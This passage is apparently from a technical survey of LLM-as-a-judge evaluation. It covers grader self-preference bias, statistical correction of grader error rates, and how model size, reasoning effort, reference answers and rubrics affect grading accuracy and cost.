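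Self-preference, a grader's tendency to favor its own outputs, is one source of such differences. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measures it on two benchmarks where a program can check every criterion: IFEval, which has instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench, where the criteria are unit tests for code. Twelve models graded each other's outputs and their own. For each grader, the paper divides the share of failed criteria that the grader wrongly passed on its own outputs by the same share on outputs from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means equal treatment.

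On LiveCodeBench the ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6 for GPT-oss-120B and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was also the most accurate grader, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so an accurate grader can still have a high ratio. But a grader that accurate gives few false passes of any kind, so even a ratio of 20 between two small error rates may not change a score much. On IFEval, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were significantly above 1.

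GPT-5's mistakes may be harder to spot because it is the stronger programmer. To test this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the outputs by how often all 12 graders misjudged them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups. GPT-oss-120B's ratio fell to 1.1 in the hardest group, so difficulty may explain much of its apparent bias there.

The effect on published scores is clearest on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with 48,562 criteria written by people. No program can check these criteria, so the researchers used the majority verdict of five graders as the reference and adjusted for each grader's general leniency. GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points too high out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B scored itself 10.9 points too high. The Llama models did not clearly favor themselves. Criteria that penalize a response for doing something wrong were more vulnerable to self-preference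 than positive ones, and so were questions about communication and emergency referrals.

These models date from 2025, but newer ones show a similar pattern. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practicing physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, with the models' names hidden. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven did, by 1.22 places on average. The preference persisted without a rubric and weakened slightly when the names were revealed.

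Grading a model with a different model from the same vendor may still bias the score. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested four older open-weight families in pairwise comparisons where no grader saw its own outputs. Graders supported answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than graders from other families did. The average difference, 6.7 points, is larger than eight of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a chatbot ranking.

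That study also shows that self-preference is easy to mismeasure. Comparing a grader's support for its own family with its support for other families can confuse quality with bias, because a better family deserves more support. By this method, Qwen seemed strongly biased (16 points) and Yi seemed fair (−0.4). When Awuni and colleagues instead compared different graders' support for the same family's answers, Qwen and Yi both had a bias of 7.6 points.

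In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue that most measured self-preference comes from the grader's uncertainty rather than favoritism. A model that got a question wrong may also be unsure how to grade it, and may then pick a wrong answer whichever model wrote it. They replaced the grader's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how much the grader's support fell. This control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference on average, and about half of the earlier findings were no longer significant. The models they tested were mostly small or old.

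A model is likely to be a poor grader on the questions it gets wrong. Its specificity can therefore be lower for its own answers than for those of a model that fails on other questions, even if it doesn't favor its own writing. Adding more test items will not remove the resulting bias, whatever its cause.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the error rates are known, one can solve the formula for the true rate:

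θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For the safety example, the correction gives (0.068 + 0.95 − 1)/0.9 = 0.02, which is the true rate.

In practice, researchers have to estimate the error rates from a calibration set, which adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that includes it:

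θ + d ± z × √[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ² × q1(1 − q1)/m1] / (q0 + q1 − 1)

In this formula, n is the number of test items, m0 and m1 are the numbers of truly negative and truly positive calibration items, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The three terms under the root represent uncertainty about the reported score, the specificity and the sensitivity. Before using the formula, one adds an imaginary success and failure to each class of calibration items, and about two of each to the test set. For example, 95 right out of 100 calibration items becomes 96 out of 102. This adjustment makes the interval more reliable in small samples. It also requires shifting the center slightly, by d = 2z² × [θ × q1(1 − q1)/m1 − (1 − θ) × q0(1 − q0)/m0]. One then drops any part of the interval below 0 or above 1.

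When the test set is very large, the calibration set determines the width of the confidence interval. Lee and colleagues give an example in which a grader with a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.9 produces a score of 30%. They say that about 200 calibration items, split equally between the classes, make the interval shorter than 0.1, but the formula gives about 180 items per class, or 360 in total.

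The example is also favorable, because the corrected score is exactly zero and the half of the interval below zero is cut off. If the same grader reported 50%, an interval of 0.1 would require about 900 calibration items. A grader with 0.95 on both measures that reported 59% would require only about 120. Much of the money saved by using a cheap grader can therefore go to paying experts for labels.

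An equal split is rarely the best one. Lee and colleagues suggest labeling a pilot sample of, for example, ten items per class and using it to estimate κ = (1 − q0)/(1 − q1), the ratio of the two error rates. Out of m calibration items in total, the number of truly positive ones should then be about

m1 = m / [1 + (1/p − 1) × √κ]

In their example κ is 3, so 200 items would split into 40 positive and 160 negative. A class gets more labels if the grader makes more mistakes on it or if it is more common in the test. On a safety test, this usually means that most of the labels go to harmless responses.

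Rare harms are hard to measure even after correction. If a grader with 0.95 on both measures labels 6.8% of responses harmful, and the calibration set has 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses, the interval for the true harm rate runs from 0 to about 6%. Narrowing it to half a percentage point either way would take about 8,700 labeled harmless responses. Experts could reach the same precision without a grader by labeling about 3,000 responses chosen at random. Lee and colleagues show that, for a grader with 0.95 on both measures, correction works better than using the same number of labels directly on the test only if the true rate is between about 6% and 94%. For a grader with less than about 0.85 on both, correction never works better.

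*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to a GPT-5.4 grader that judged whether pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers were similar. On 164 calibration pairs, the grader's sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity was 0.968. Correcting the results for the full set of 65,704 pairs required assuming that both values held there too.

### When the correction fails

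A small calibration set can produce impossible results. With three negative labels, the estimate of specificity can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. If it is 2/3 and the sensitivity is reasonably high, every reported rate below 33% becomes negative after correction. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one dataset had three negative labels, and three of its four corrected rates fell below zero. The paper kept the raw rates as its main result.

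More labels don't always help. Of the 35 corrected values in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), 30 exceed 1, and 28 of these have confidence intervals entirely above 1. The study seems to have applied the formula to the graders' own accuracy instead of a rate of positive verdicts, for which it is meant. If so, the problem comes from misapplying the formula, not from the sample size.

Using one calibration set for several models is a more serious risk because a wrong result can still look plausible. The correction is valid only if the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity for every model. If it does, reusing the set avoids the expense of new labels, and the correction stays valid when the true rate changes.

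Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on multiple-choice questions with known answers from MMLU-Pro. The graders saw the reasoning of two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, without the final answer letter. Fiedler estimated the graders' error rates from Qwen's answers and used them to correct both models' scores. On biology, Gemma's true score was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. With Mistral Large as the grader, Gemma scored 12.7 points lower than Qwen before correction and 33 points lower after it, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49.

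The correction could not have fixed the order of the two models. When the error rates are the same for both models, the corrected gap is the reported gap divided by J, here −0.127/0.38 = −0.33. Dividing by a positive number below 1 enlarges the gap without changing its sign.

The underlying problem was that Mistral Large recognized 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Fiedler derives the bias that results when model A's score is corrected with error rates from model B:

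bias = [θA × (q1A − q1B) − (1 − θA) × (q0A − q0B)] / JB

The formula divides the mismatch in error rates by J, so the same mismatch shifts the corrected score more when the grader is poor. For Gemma, the formula gives a shift of about −46 points, which accounts for most of the drop from a true score of 77% to a corrected score of 24%.

Using separate calibration sets removed the false certainty, but the resulting interval, from −64 to +53 points, was too wide to be useful. Prediction-powered inference, which adjusts a score using the grader's errors on a labeled sample of the same model's answers, correctly showed Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 15 points, three times the true size.

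Fiedler recommends checking J for each model, and how much the values differ, before trusting a shared correction. On biology, J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma, which is a clear warning. On mathematics the difference was not statistically significant, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the models were practically tied. These graders were weak, with J between 0.09 and 0.67 on the two subjects, and they had no reference answers. A grader with a J of 0.9 would not remove a mismatch, but would magnify it by only 11%.

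The same problem arises when agents' transcripts differ. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of web agents in which three graders recognized 84% to 88% of the successes in the shortest third of transcripts but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. An agent that works in many small steps would therefore score too low. In the paper's own partly simulated benchmark of four agents, applying the same correction to every agent left errors of up to 24.5 points and never produced the right ranking in 250 attempts, even with the exact average error rates.

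One remedy is to estimate error rates separately for different kinds of transcript, but this takes many labels. Ameur and colleagues divided transcripts into 48 groups by length, type of task and use of tools, and required at least five labels of each class in a group. With 600 labels, the groups that met this standard covered 21% of the transcripts they wanted to score, and with 4,800 they covered 80%. Having people check a random sample of each agent's transcripts worked much better and kept the bias below 0.3 points.

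### Limiting the error rates to plausible values

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses the problem of small calibration sets. It estimates the true failure rate, the sensitivity and the false-positive rate (1 − q0) together, rather than estimating the error rates first and then correcting the score. The estimates are the values that best fit both the labeled sample and the much larger set of responses that only the grader has scored. The method restricts the failure rate to between 0 and 1, which rules out impossible results.

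They also restrict each error rate to a 75% credible interval, a range that the labeled sample makes plausible. For example, if the grader caught 18 of 20 harmful responses, its sensitivity must lie between about 0.78 and 0.94. More labels narrow the range.

The restriction makes the estimate less variable but can bias it, because a 75% interval will miss the true value fairly often. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot responses, the method lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with prediction-powered inference and similar methods, roughly the same improvement as adding 10% more labels. A version that treats responses separately according to the grader's confidence lowered it by up to about 30%, roughly the same as adding 40% more labels. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

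If the limits are wrong and stay fixed, collecting more data does not remove the bias, and an unrestricted estimate eventually does better. When failures are rare, a wrong limit on the false-positive rate biases the estimate far more than an equally wrong limit on sensitivity, for the same reason that specificity matters most on a safety test. Shen and colleagues also assume that the labeled and unlabeled responses come from the same evaluated model, so although their method makes better use of a small calibration set, it does not justify reusing that set for another model.

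## Larger models and longer reasoning: what each adds to accuracy

Using a larger model or letting the same model reason for longer makes a single grader's verdicts more accurate, up to a point. In most published comparisons, the smallest models are clearly worse, and above them accuracy levels off while the cost keeps rising. Where it levels off depends on the task, and a grader that does well on one task can do badly on another.

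### ProfBench

*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung et al., 2025) tested more than 40 models and settings as graders of professional reports. For the study, 38 experts in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting wrote 80 tasks of the kind they might give a junior colleague, each with around 15 to 60 yes-or-no criteria. For example, a report on one finance task meets a criterion if it states that breaching a fund's liquidity policy could hurt its credit rating. The experts then marked reports by o3, Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1 against every criterion, which produced 7,347 trusted labels.

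These labels are unusually consistent. When two more experts in the same field relabeled 1,127 items, Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two raters, was 0.912.

The grader sees one report and one criterion, without the original task, and answers yes or no. Models that don't reason write a single token, and reasoning models can write up to 32,000 tokens before they answer. Wang and colleagues ran each grader once on half the data, about 3,500 verdicts, and kept the other half private. They calculated the cost of one pass from 2025 list prices, without discounts.

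They also measured whether a grader favors some of the three evaluated models over others. For each model, they subtracted the share of criteria that the experts marked as met from the share that the grader marked as met. The bias index is the largest of the three differences minus the smallest. GPT-4.1-nano scored o3's reports 14.5 points too low but Grok 4's only 0.7 points too low, so its index is 13.8, and a comparison of o3 with Grok 4 would be wrong by that much. GPT-4.1 scored all three models about 5 points too high, so its index is only 0.9.

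The overall score is the macro-F1 minus the bias index, both out of 100. Weighting the two equally is arbitrary, so the table shows each separately.

| Grader | Reasoning | Macro-F1 | Bias index | Overall | Cost of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | none | 67.9 | 13.8 | 54.1 | $0.56 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | none | 76.4 | 1.5 | 74.9 | $2.26 |
| GPT-4.1 | none | 76.3 | 0.9 | 75.4 | $11.31 |
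| Claude Sonnet 4 | off | 75.2 | 5.0 | 70.2 | $20.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | on | 74.0 | 3.1 | 70.9 | $62.64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (open-weight) | low | 77.3 | 0.6 | 76.7 | $0.50 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (open-weight) | low and high, mixed | 78.7 | 0.5 | 78.2 | $0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | on | 78.4 | 0.3 | 78.1 | $7.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | on | 79.2 | 1.0 | 78.2 | $41.46 |

### Where size stops helping

Moving from GPT-4.1-nano to GPT-4.1-mini costs $1.70 more per pass and raises the overall score by 20.8 points. Moving from GPT-4.1-mini to GPT-4.1 costs another $9.05 and adds only 0.5 points. That gain comes from GPT-4.1's lower bias index, since its macro-F1 is slightly below GPT-4.1-mini's.

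A difference of half a point could easily be chance. Repeated runs of GPT-4.1 varied by no more than 0.2 points, but reruns measure only the grader's randomness. A different set of criteria would also change the result. If two graders disagree on 10% of 3,500 verdicts, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about 0.5 points. The uncertainty is larger than that because the criteria come from only about 40 tasks.

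Vendors rarely publish the size of their models, so price is often the only clue. Meta's open-weight Llama models are an exception. In the Llama 3.1 series, going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters added 7.6 points to the overall score. Going from 70 billion to 405 billion added only 0.9 points and raised the cost of a pass from $0.22 to $4.54. Better training improved the score more than this last increase in size did. Llama 3.3, a later model with 70 billion parameters, scored 74.1, higher than any of the three Llama 3.1 models, and a pass still cost $0.22.

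The graders' accuracy levels off far below the experts'. When a grader passes about as many items as the experts do, kappa is twice the macro-F1 (as a fraction) minus one, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's macro-F1 of 79.2 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.58, compared with 0.912 among the experts. Noise in the labels can't explain a gap this large. In chemistry, no grader at any price had a macro-F1 much above 70.

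Wang and colleagues chose GPT-OSS-120B as the benchmark's official grader. High reasoning effort gave better results on physics, chemistry and questions of style, and low effort gave better results on everything else, so they set the effort accordingly. This combination of settings matched Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score at less than 2% of the cost.

However, they picked the mixture on the same verdicts they then scored it on, so part of its lead over low effort alone (76.7) and high effort alone (75.4) is probably luck. The private half of the data could provide a fair test. The case for a cheap grader doesn't depend on the mixture, because low effort alone cost $0.50 and was already within 1.5 points of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

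### The price of reasoning

Claude Sonnet 4 reads a little over 1,900 tokens per verdict, with or without reasoning. It writes one token without reasoning and 810 on average with it. Each output token costs five times as much as an input token. Over the whole pass, reasoning raises the cost of output from five cents to $42, while the cost of input stays at about $20.

Reasoning tripled Sonnet 4's cost and raised its overall score by 0.7 points. It agreed with the experts slightly less, with macro-F1 falling by 1.2. The overall score rose only because Sonnet 4 treated the three evaluated models more evenly, which lowered the bias index by 1.9.

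When output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, generating R tokens of reasoning after a prompt of F tokens multiplies the cost by about 1 + 5R/F, which is 3.1 for Sonnet 4.

Reasoning was better value for other models. It raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's overall score from 73.4 to 78.1 and its cost from $1.87 to $7.92. GPT-5-nano had the largest gain per dollar, rising from 55.0 at minimal effort to 73.6 at low effort for 19 cents more. At low effort, it wrote only about 140 tokens per verdict.

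Raising reasoning effort above low improved scores little or not at all. GPT-5 scored 76.3 at low effort for $11.58 and 76.0 at high effort for $30.34. GPT-5-nano fell to 71.9 at high effort. One reason is that six of the seven OpenAI models tested at both levels had a higher bias index at high effort. Wang and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning strengthens self-preference, because these graders became more generous to o3, another OpenAI model. This is a guess, and for several of the graders the increase was under one point.

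### The same model with and without reasoning

Two studies measure how reasoning affects grading accuracy across different kinds of question, using the open-weight Qwen3 models, which can run with reasoning on or off. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested versions with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on RewardBench, a set of prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. The graders compared each pair of responses in both orders. The researchers also tried to improve the non-reasoning graders by giving them worked examples or a rubric. The table shows the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter version in percent.

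| Category | Plain | With reasoning | With seven examples | With a rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1 | 96.1 | 94.3 | 93.2 |
| Difficult chat | 60.1 | 78.8 | 69.4 | 68.9 |
| Safety | 84.2 | 87.7 | 91.7 | 95.3 |
| Mathematics and code | 77.1 | 96.1 | 79.2 | 78.5 |
| Average | 79.1 | 89.7 | 83.6 | 84.0 |
| Relative compute | 1 | 1.8 | 8.2 | 1.3 |

Reasoning raised accuracy by about 10 points on average at all three sizes. Almost all of the 4-billion-parameter model's gain came from difficult chat and from mathematics and code. Reasoning also made this model more consistent. When the researchers swapped the order of the two responses, it kept its verdict 91% of the time with reasoning and 83% without.

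On safety items, the rubric and the examples both did better than reasoning. Jayarao and colleagues attribute this to the task, which is to apply a policy that a rubric can spell out. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, reasoning raised safety accuracy by 0.1 points and the rubric by 12.9. The smallest model was less able to use a rubric, and its safety accuracy fell when it was given one.

A grader can be too small for reasoning to make it accurate. Even with reasoning, the 0.6-billion-parameter model was right 47% of the time on difficult chat and 48% on safety, slightly worse than guessing.

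The compute figures make reasoning look cheaper than it would be on a vendor's bill, because they count arithmetic operations, and reading a token takes about as many as writing one. Suppose the plain request has 1,000 input tokens and compute is proportional to tokens. Reasoning then adds about 820 output tokens, which, at five times the input price, cost as much as 4,100 input tokens. Seven examples add about 7,160 input tokens, but they are identical in every request, so with a 90% caching discount they cost as much as about 720 uncached tokens. Examples could then be cheaper than reasoning, although they would still be less accurate on everything except safety.

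*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger overhead because it counts the tokens the grader generates. The study used three sizes of Qwen3 on pairwise comparisons.

| Parameters | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Tokens, relative to no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 70.0% | 78.4% | 19 times |
| 4 billion | 82.0% | 86.5% | 6 times |
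| 8 billion | 82.2% | 87.9% | 6 times |

Reasoning improved accuracy mainly in mathematics and code. On safety and knowledge questions, it helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy. Zhang and colleagues identify three patterns in individual cases.

Reasoning helps when the grader has to check something. In one example, the question was how many factors of 7 are in the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 50. Without reasoning, the grader chose the more detailed response, which missed the second factor of 7 in 49. With reasoning, it calculated the answer itself as 8 and chose the correct response.

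Reasoning is redundant when the answer is obvious. For example, a grader compared two explanations of why Mars looks red, one citing iron oxide and the other copper oxide. It chose correctly both with and without reasoning, so the money spent on reasoning was wasted.

Reasoning makes the grader less accurate when it leads the grader to consider things that don't matter. Without reasoning, the grader picked the better response to a medical question with several options. With reasoning, it decided the question was about just one of the options, testing a patient's sense of vibration, and chose the worse response.

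These examples are hand-picked, so they suggest why the results differ between subjects but not how often each pattern occurs. They fit the measured gains in both studies, and they explain why Zhang and colleagues later trained a router that switches reasoning on only for items where it is likely to help.

### Test coverage: a different order of graders

ProfBench asks for yes-or-no verdicts on narrow criteria. Huang, Chew and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Scalable Test Coverage Evaluation*, asked for a single percentage instead. Their graders read a description of a software feature and a script of tests for it, and estimated how much of the required behavior the tests covered. Three senior engineers provided the trusted scores for 100 scripts, and the researchers ran 20 combinations of model and reasoning effort five times each. These are some of the results:

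| Grader | Reasoning effort | Average error, in points | Within 5 points | Cost per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | – | 6.07 | 57% | $1.01 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | – | 8.61 | 67% | $0.76 |
| GPT-4.1 | – | 8.14 | 56% | $15.23 |
| GPT-5 Nano | low | 9.70 | 52% | $0.74 |
| GPT-5 Nano | high | 17.01 | 30% | $4.66 |
| GPT-5 | low | 7.69 | 38% | $23.57 |
| GPT-5 | high | 6.16 | 46% | $78.96 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | low | 14.00 | 39% | $0.75 |

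Costs ranged from $0.45 to $78.96 per 1,000 gradings and had little to do with accuracy. GPT-4o Mini, an old model, had the smallest average error. GPT-5 at high effort had an average error within 0.1 points of GPT-4o Mini's, at 78 times the price. More reasoning made GPT-5 more accurate, but it made GPT-5 Nano and both open-weight GPT-OSS models less accurate.

The graders rank very differently here than on ProfBench. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the best graders on ProfBench, had more than twice GPT-4o Mini's error here. GPT-4.1 Nano was among the worst there but was almost as accurate as GPT-4.1 here. Nano also came within five points of the engineers' scores more often than any other grader, though its average error was larger than GPT-4o Mini's.

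A low average error doesn't prove that a grader can distinguish good scripts from poor ones. An automated pipeline using one model, GPT-4.1, wrote all 100 scripts. If their true scores are similar, a grader that always gives a typical score will also have a low average error.

Cheap models also failed more often to return valid output. GPT-OSS-20B at high effort did so on the first attempt only 85% of the time, and Huang and colleagues calculate that retries raised its cost by 18%. At these prices, the increase was 10 cents per 1,000 gradings.

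### OSWorld-Pro: newer models and longer inputs

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three more recent graders, all GPT-5.6 models, at six levels of reasoning effort each. The benchmark has 305 tasks in which an agent operates a computer through its screen, for example to build a spreadsheet and then copy a chart from it into a presentation. The researchers broke each task into an average of nine subgoals. The grader reads the full record of an attempt, including a screenshot for each step, and labels each step with the subgoal it was aimed at, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal.

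The table gives the average macro-F1 over these four labels and the share of subgoals for which the grader correctly judged whether the agent had completed them. The last row compares a second person's independent labels with the first person's.

| Grader | Reasoning effort | Step labels | Subgoals | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (small) | none | 71.0 | 84.3% | $9.53 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (small) | maximum | 75.7 | 91.2% | $15.45 |
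| GPT-5.6 Terra (middle) | none | 77.2 | 91.5% | $95.36 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (middle) | maximum | 80.9 | 93.9% | $155.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (large) | none | 74.8 | 83.8% | $188.99 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (large) | low | 78.4 | 89.1% | $192.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (large) | maximum | 82.0 | 94.1% | $249.60 |
| Second human | – | 95.4 | 95.6% | – |

On subgoals, the small model at maximum effort was more accurate than the large one at low effort, at a twelfth of the cost. Reasoning was good value because it added little to the cost of processing such long inputs, which average about 145,000 tokens per attempt. Moving Sol from no reasoning to maximum effort raised its cost by only 32%, whereas reasoning tripled Sonnet 4's cost on ProfBench.

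The cost of each extra percentage point of subgoals then rises steeply. It is less than $1 when Luna's effort is turned up to the maximum, about $52 when Luna is replaced with Terra at maximum effort, and about $470 when Terra is replaced with Sol. Going from Terra to Sol gains only 0.2 points, which is well within the variation between runs.

Grading one attempt costs about 82 cents with Sol at maximum effort and 5 cents with Luna. Running Claude Opus 5 as the evaluated agent costs $3.36 per task, so grading with Sol would add roughly a quarter to the cost of evaluating it, and grading with Luna would add less than 2%. When Luna is the agent, an attempt costs 51 cents, less than grading it with Sol.

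More reasoning didn't improve every label. Sol's macro-F1 for whether a subgoal was feasible fell from 67.5 without reasoning to 61.9 at maximum effort. People judged the subgoal infeasible in 15.3% of steps. Sol did so in 9.7% without reasoning and 5.1% at maximum effort, so it wrongly judged that the agent could succeed more often when it reasoned longer. The comparison is slightly uneven because Wang and colleagues score feasibility only on steps where the grader has identified the right subgoal, and those steps differ between settings.

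Models also sometimes scored lower with a little reasoning than with none. Terra averaged 77.2 on the step labels without reasoning, 75.6 at low effort and 76.2 at medium effort. Anyone who tests a model at only one setting could therefore misjudge what it can do.

### Whether the ranking survives a cheaper grader

A cheaper grader may be good enough for a leaderboard if it ranks the evaluated models in the same order as a more expensive one would. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this on ResearcherBench, a set of 65 open questions about AI research with 931 weighted criteria. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each graded the answers of three systems that search the literature and write reports. Each system's score is the weighted share of criteria its answers met.

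| | Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini DeepResearch | 0.692 | 0.810 |
| OpenAI DeepResearch | 0.620 | 0.771 |
| Grok 3 DeepSearch | 0.579 | 0.618 |
| Cost of grading all three | $111.58 | $18.48 |

Both graders ranked the three systems in the same order overall, and Gemini 3 Flash cost about a sixth as much. The matching order is only weak evidence that the cheaper grader is safe to use, because there are just six ways to order three systems. The graders agreed on the full order for only 15 of the 65 individual questions (23%), compared with 17% expected by chance. They agreed more often on the best system, for 57% of questions compared with 33% by chance.

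The gaps between systems changed much more than the order did. OpenAI's lead over Grok was 0.04 with Sonnet and 0.15 with Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini DeepResearch's lead over OpenAI's system was statistically significant with Sonnet (p = 0.003) but not with Gemini 3 Flash (p = 0.22). An earlier evaluation with Claude Sonnet 3.5 put OpenAI's system slightly ahead.

The gap between the top two systems was 0.39 standard deviations with Sonnet as the grader and 0.16 with Gemini 3 Flash. If these estimates were exact, detecting the gap with 80% probability would take about 50 questions with Sonnet and 300 with Gemini 3 Flash. Grading six times as many questions would cancel out Gemini 3 Flash's sixfold saving, and the three systems would also have to answer the extra questions.

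The comparison has no human verdicts, so it doesn't show whether Sonnet is the more accurate grader. The two graders disagreed on 21.5% of the criteria, and in three-quarters of these cases Gemini 3 Flash passed an answer that Sonnet failed. Gemini 3 Flash showed no sign of favoring its own vendor, since its scores exceeded Sonnet's by more for OpenAI's system (0.15) than for Google's (0.12).

### Where a more expensive grader still leads

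The advantage of larger models is clearest when grading requires fine distinctions. On OSWorld-Pro, all three GPT-5.6 models (Luna, Terra and Sol) at maximum effort could usually tell whether a step had completed a subgoal, with a macro-F1 of 93 to 95. They found it much harder to tell whether a step had made progress. Luna scored 52.8, Terra 69.2 and Sol 74.7, compared with 94.1 for the second human. Luna is therefore a reasonable choice for someone who only needs the share of completed subgoals, but studying where agents waste their time is a reason to pay for Sol.

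Rating scales are also harder than yes-or-no questions. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash grade 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. It matched the reference label on 87% of yes-or-no judgments of factual accuracy, but only 38% to 58% of the time on four rating scales. Its misses on the scales were usually just one step off, and part of the drop comes from having more options.

A grader that has to verify difficult work needs some minimum ability, but much of the better graders' advantage here comes from reasoning rather than price. On ProfBench's physics criteria, GPT-4.1-nano had a macro-F1 of 69.8, GPT-4.1-mini 83.9 and GPT-5 at high effort 90.2. GPT-OSS-120B at high effort reached 89.5 at one thirty-fourth of GPT-5's cost. In the study by Jayarao and colleagues, the accuracy of small Qwen3 models with reasoning on still rose with size, from 70% for the smallest to 96% for the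 largest on mathematics and code.

Very small graders are also more likely to treat evaluated models unequally. ProfBench's bias index was 13.8 for GPT-4.1-nano, 10.1 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and 8.2 for GPT-5-nano at minimal effort. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at or below 1.0, as did GPT-OSS-120B at low effort, which cost 50 cents. But the most expensive grader in the comparison, Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning, had an index of 3.1.

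## Reference answers and rubrics: how they let cheaper graders keep up

The material a grader is given can matter as much as the choice of model. Without a reference answer, the grader has to work out whether an answer is right, so its own ability limits its accuracy. A reference reduces the task mainly to comparing two texts, which even small models can often do. The benefit depends on the quality of the reference and how much correct answers can differ from it.

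### Solving and comparing

A grader that has no reference answers, solves every question itself and passes the answers that match its own can rank a worse model above a perfect one. If the grader gets 70% of the questions right, a perfect model scores only 70%. A second model that gives exactly the same answers as the grader, mistakes included, scores 100% even though it is right only 70% of the time.

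Real graders do better than this because checking an answer can be easier than finding one. But the problem gets worse when the evaluated model is stronger than the grader, because the questions only the stronger model can solve are probably the ones the grader judges worst. Statistical correction can't fully make up for this, since no method can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half when the grader is no more accurate than the evaluated model.

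A correct answer in the prompt makes the grader's own problem-solving ability much less important. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 19 hard competition problems with whole-number answers. Half of the solutions to be graded ended in the right answer. When the small open-weight model Qwen3-30B graded without the answer, only 60% of the solutions it passed were right, not much better than the 50% expected from passing solutions at random. With the answer, 92% were right. For the larger GPT-OSS-120B, the share rose from 86% to almost 100%, so the gap between the two graders shrank from 26 points to 7.

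### The same grader with and without help

A proof can't be checked against a single number, and a valid proof may be very different from the reference. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a reference helps in grading proofs. Its dataset, ProofBench, has 435 model-written proofs of 145 competition problems, which experts scored from 0 to 7. Six graders scored the proofs with no help, with a reference solution, with a marking scheme (a rubric that assigns points to the steps of that problem), or with both. The table shows their average error in points.

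| Grader | No help | Reference | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The marking scheme helped every grader more than the reference did. o4-mini with the scheme was more accurate than o3 with only the reference. With neither, R1 was 1.16 points worse than o3, but when both had the scheme, it was only 0.23 points worse. The reference alone barely helped R1. But even with the scheme, GPT-4o was less accurate than o3 with neither.

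Graders without help erred mostly by grading bad proofs too generously. On proofs the experts gave 0 to 2 points, o3's grades averaged 1.7 points higher without help than with it. On proofs the experts gave 5 to 7 points, its grades averaged 0.8 points lower without help. Both errors make good and bad proofs look more alike, which shrinks the differences between the evaluated models.

The scheme may help partly by showing the grader how these particular experts awarded points, because the experts used the same schemes. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote those schemes from the reference solutions. When Ma and colleagues had it write new ones with the same prompt, o3 graded less accurately. A scheme may therefore help less when the grader only has to decide between pass and fail.

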